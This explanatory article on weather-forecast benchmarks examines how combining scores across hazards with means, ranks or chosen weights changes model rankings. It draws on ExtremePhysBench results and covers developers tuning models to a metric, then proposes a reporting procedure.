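Model A wins with the first heat baseline and model B with the second, although neither model's forecasts have changed. The winner changes because the baselines determine how much a degree of heat error counts relative to a kilometre of landfall error. With a 2 °C baseline, a 1 °C improvement adds 50 points of heat skill, as much as a 100 km improvement adds to landfall skill. With a 4 °C baseline, it adds only as much as a 50 km improvement. Model A is 1 °C better on heat and 80 km worse on landfall, so it wins only with the 2 °C baseline. A weak baseline for a hazard therefore makes differences between models on that hazard count for less.

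Computer engineers have the same problem when they compare processors. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) warns that under an arithmetic mean the choice of baseline can change the ranking, while a geometric mean is unaffected. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) also considers the geometric mean appropriate for values in different units. With a weight $w$ on landfall, it is

$$\bar{e} = e_{\text{heat}}^{\,1-w} \; e_{\text{landfall}}^{\,w}$$

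With equal weights, A's geometric mean is √(1 × 200) = 14.1 and B's is √(2 × 120) = 15.5. Dividing the errors by a baseline scales both means by the same factor, so A is about 9% better whichever baseline the tester chooses.

But the geometric mean also sets an exchange rate between errors. With equal weights, halving the heat error always makes up for doubling the landfall error. This is true whether the landfall error rises from 20 to 40 km, which might not affect an evacuation, or from 200 to 400 km, which could put the warning in the wrong state. The ranking also depends on the weights, with B overtaking A once landfall has more than 58% of the weight.

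A near-perfect result on one hazard can also dominate a geometric mean, because one error close to zero pulls the whole product toward zero. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for general time-series forecasting, therefore limits each relative error to between 0.01 and 100. In weather tests, it is safer to average the scores within each hazard before taking a geometric mean across hazards. With a geometric mean over individual events, one lucky forecast could decide the outcome, and a proper score could become improper.

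Ranks have no units. *What are the best systems?* (2022) shows that multiplying the scores on one task by a constant can change a ranking based on averages but not one based on ranks. However, ranks ignore the size of each win, and adding a model can change how two others compare. A and B tie on average rank, with one win each. Adding a third model with errors of 1.5 °C and 210 km puts A ahead of B, while adding one with errors of 3 °C and 150 km instead puts B ahead of A.

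Any combined score also needs a rule for models that don't forecast every hazard. Zhao and colleagues compare models on a normalised scale and give zero to a model that can't process a type of data. That rule would penalise Pangu-Weather heavily for not predicting rain, but leaving rain out of its average wouldn't penalise it at all. *fev-bench* gives a failed forecast the baseline's error. This seems fairest for weather, because someone whose model doesn't forecast rain would get a rain forecast from another source.

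### ExtremePhysBench as a test of aggregation

Wang and colleagues went further than most in combining scores across hazards. ExtremePhysBench measures whether a forecast reproduces the physical structure of an event, using 25 quantities such as the flow of moisture into a rainstorm or the warmth of a cyclone's core. Ten apply to every event. Heat and cold share five more, and rain and cyclones have five each. For each quantity, the team computes the RMSE against ERA5, $E$, and converts it to a score out of 100:

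$$q = 100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}, \qquad S = C\,\tau$$

$C$ is a typical size for the quantity, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the team chose. For the wind circling within 150 km of a cyclone's centre, $C$ is 40 m/s and $\tau$ is 0.25, so $S$ is 10 m/s. An error of 5 m/s scores 78, one of 10 m/s scores 37, and one of 20 m/s scores 2.

The scales are the same for every model and event, so adding a model to the comparison doesn't change the others' scores, as it can with ranks. The formula also limits how much one very bad forecast can lower an average, which is a drawback for impact-based verification. Errors of 20 and 30 m/s both score close to zero, even though the larger one could lead to many more deaths.

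The team groups related quantities into physical families so that processes measured by many quantities don't dominate the score. It averages over lead times, then within each family, then across families. The shared and event-specific groups each make up half of an event's score, and every event counts equally within its category. The overall score uses only the ten shared quantities and weights the four categories equally. Because there are 314 heat events and 106 cold ones, each cold event has about three times as much influence on the overall score as each heat event.

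| Model | Overall | Heat | Cold | Heavy rain | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | **46.0** | **59.6** | **39.9** | **34.8** | 57.8 |
| Aurora | 42.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 29.8 | **62.1** |
| GraphCast | 42.4 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| FourCastNet v2 (SFNO) | 38.0 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 58.6 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
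| GFS, physics-based | 26.8 | 35.2 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 41.7 |

FengWu has the best overall score but comes fifth on cyclones. It scores 70 on the winds around the centre, the lowest of the six AI models, while Aurora scores 87. A weather service in the Philippines that chose by overall score would get the AI model whose cyclone circulation agrees least well with ERA5. The overall score can't reflect this weakness directly because it leaves out cyclone-specific quantities.

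The best-scoring model also changes within a hazard. For heavy rain, GraphCast does best on the amount of water vapour and FengWu on how the vapour moves and gathers. For cyclones, Aurora does best on circulation and GraphCast on the warm core. In the cold events, Aurora beats FengWu by only 12.26 to 11.95 on how well the thickness of air layers matches their temperature. The team did not calculate uncertainty for these family scores, so such a small difference may not be meaningful.

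The GFS and FourCastNet 3 rows need particular caution. The AI models started from ERA5, which is also the reference for the scores, while GFS started from NOAA's own analysis. FourCastNet 3 is an ensemble model, but the team ran only one member. The double penalty lowers the score of a single detailed member more than that of a smooth average, so the low score doesn't show that the full ensemble is poor.

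The team tested its choices by halving and doubling the tolerances and by giving equal weight to each quantity instead of each family. No ranking within a hazard changed, and in the overall ranking only Aurora and GraphCast swapped places. The tests did not vary the weights between hazards. If the four category scores are averaged with increasing weight on cyclones and equal weights on the other three, FengWu leads until cyclones have about 48% of the weight. GraphCast then leads up to about 57%, and Aurora leads beyond that. FengWu's first place is therefore fairly secure for a global user but doubtful for a country whose main danger is cyclones.

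Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The team reports 95% intervals for the gap between FengWu and each of the other five AI models, overall and in each category, without correcting for these 25 comparisons. On cyclones, Aurora leads FengWu by 4.3 points (interval 1.9 to 6.9) and GraphCast leads it by 3.1 (0.7 to 5.8). Judging by the width of the intervals, Aurora's lead would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but GraphCast's would not.

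### Equal errors, different storms

For heat and heavy rain, the 25 physical measures rank the seven systems in exactly the same order as a combined RMSE ranking on wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-level height. A developer who only wanted to know which model was best for those hazards could have used RMSE. For cyclones the two rankings are less similar, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

Models with similar errors can have different physics scores. For Storm Meari, which formed in August 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 fields checked (five variables at three heights), but their physics scores were 38.76 and 29.25, respectively.

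This can happen because RMSE measures the size of errors but not how they are arranged. Two forecasts have the same RMSE if their winds are both wrong by 10 m/s everywhere around a cyclone's eye. If the wind is too weak everywhere, the circulation is 10 m/s too slow and scores 37. If it is too strong on one side and too weak on the other, the average circulation is right and scores 100.

The team looked for cases with similar field errors and large gaps in the physics score, so Meari doesn't show how often such differences occur. The gap was as small as 3.71 points with other tolerances and weights. Meari is also an exception to the general pattern, since GraphCast has the better average score on cyclones.

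A realistic structure doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Because ExtremePhysBench ignores errors in a cyclone's position, a forecast storm with the right structure could score 100 even if it was heading for the wrong city. The rain measures describe the moisture around the event but not how much rain falls. None of the 25 quantities is a temperature or wind at the ground, where people live. The scores can help a developer find out why a model's storms are too weak, but an emergency manager would learn more from landfall errors.

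### When the metric becomes the target

Developers who know how a benchmark will score their model can train it to do well on that score. Many AI weather models, for example, are already trained on squared error. Biegert and colleagues note that ranking these models by RMSE against physics-based models, which aren't trained to minimise squared error, arguably favours the AI models.

Training a model on a score for extremes can make its forecasts of moderate conditions worse. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025), Wessel and co-authors corrected British wind forecasts two days ahead. When they trained the correction on the threshold-weighted CRPS, forecasts of extreme wind improved and forecasts of moderate wind got worse, which they call a "body-tail trade-off". With a threshold of 40 knots, forecasts of 10 and 35 knots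 score the same, so the training doesn't keep the model accurate in that range. A crane operator who stops work at 30 knots would be worse off. The researchers propose either training on a mixture of the ordinary and threshold-weighted scores, or training one model on each and combining their forecasts.

*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports a similar limit for HRRRCast, a regional AI model. Weak radar echoes made up most of the training data, so the developers gave strong echoes more weight. In tests on a 6 km grid, this raised the fractions skill score and brought the model closer to NOAA's physics-based HRRR. Tripling the weight generally worked best for radar echoes. Stronger weighting could further improve scores at high thresholds but make the mix of weak and strong echoes less realistic, so the developers capped the weight.

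These examples use scores that cover ordinary weather or are at least proper. Training directly on some of EWB's metrics would be riskier. For example, the error for the warmest night leaves out the rest of the week.

A combined score gives developers another shortcut. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows how to reach first place with the least effort when a benchmark takes a simple mean of its task scores. The developer ranks the tasks by how much extra training would raise each score, then trains on the top ones until the total gain covers the gap. Suppose a weather benchmark averages scores out of 100 for five hazards, and a model's average is 4 points behind the leader's, so it needs more than 20 extra points in total to overtake. If tuning on heat waves alone adds 21, the model takes first place without improving its forecasts of the other four hazards.

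Testing on new events each year prevents a model from benefiting from cases it has already seen, but it doesn't stop developers from building a model around the metric. Testers can catch this by also scoring quantities that the metric leaves out, such as moderate winds or the nights before and after the warmest one. If the model improves on the metric but gets worse on these quantities, the gain may not be worth having.

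### A procedure for reporting results

Tailored and cross-event metrics measure different things, so a good report should include both. Testers should also choose the metrics before they see the results, because once they know the results they can easily find reasons to prefer the metrics that favour one model.

Before running any model, the tester should publish the events, reference data, metrics and thresholds, and name one main metric and lead time for each hazard. For cyclones, this might be the landfall error three days ahead, reported with the share of landfalls the model missed. With five hazards, comparing two models takes five main tests. Using a 1% significance level for each keeps the chance of any false positive among them to at most 5%. The tester can still publish every other metric, marked as exploratory.

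The main results should appear separately for each hazard, in their original units. "1 °C better in heat waves, 80 km worse at landfall" is more useful to a reader than a five-point difference in skill. If a benchmark includes ordinary days for a hazard, the results for those days should appear beside the results for extremes.

Alongside this profile, the report should give one proper score that covers several hazards. The threshold-weighted CRPS is the best candidate available. The tester would calculate it for high temperature, low temperature, wind and rain for every day of at least a year. The tester would first need to convert any single-value forecast into probabilities, using either Biegert and colleagues' method or neighbouring grid cells. McGovern and colleagues plan to add proper scores to EWB as it expands to ensembles, but its selected cases would not be enough for this score.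 A daily leaderboard like Brightband's could supply the continuous record of forecasts that the score needs.

Even a proper score needs a carefully chosen threshold. Loveday and Hertneky list three options: a fixed value for every place, a local percentile based on the whole year, and a local percentile that changes with the season. They chose the second because some weather agencies use it for warnings. It is also better for heat, because a seasonal percentile would count a mild spell in January as extreme. Reporting results at two or three thresholds would show whether the ranking of models depends on the threshold.

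Every difference between models should come with an uncertainty range based on whole events. The tester draws 46 heat waves at random from the benchmark's 46, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range. A continuous year has no separate events to draw from, so neighbouring stations and successive days must be handled another way. Loveday and Hertneky average over all stations at each time, then use a test that allows for errors persisting from one forecast to the next.

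If the report combines hazards into one number, it should state the weights and the reason for them. This applies to equal weights too, because other simple rules give very different answers. The next table uses the disaster records that Liu and colleagues took from EM-DAT for 1996 to 2023, excluding drought.

| Hazard | Disasters | Deaths | Weight by disasters | Weight by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
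| Heat waves | 219 | 258,696 | 3% | 41% |
| Cold waves | 288 | 15,076 | 4% | 2% |
| Extreme wind | 2,495 | 220,442 | 36% | 35% |
| Floods, matched to heavy rain | 3,966 | 130,382 | 57% | 21% |

Heat gets 3% of the weight if every disaster counts equally and 41% if every death does. Neither rule is neutral, because the number of disasters depends partly on how they are recorded (EM-DAT lists the 2022 European heat wave separately for each country) and the number of deaths depends on who counted them. Cold gets only 2% of the weight, although it kills more people than heat overall, probably because most of those deaths happen in ordinary winter weather that nobody records as a disaster.

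The report should therefore include how much the weights would have to change for another model to rank first. In ExtremePhysBench, FengWu would lead under either set of weights in the table, if the cyclone scores are used as a proxy for wind. Between models A and B, the lead changes when landfall gets 58% of the weight. A hurricane agency in Florida would probably give landfall more weight than that, and a health department in Delhi much less, so they should choose different models.
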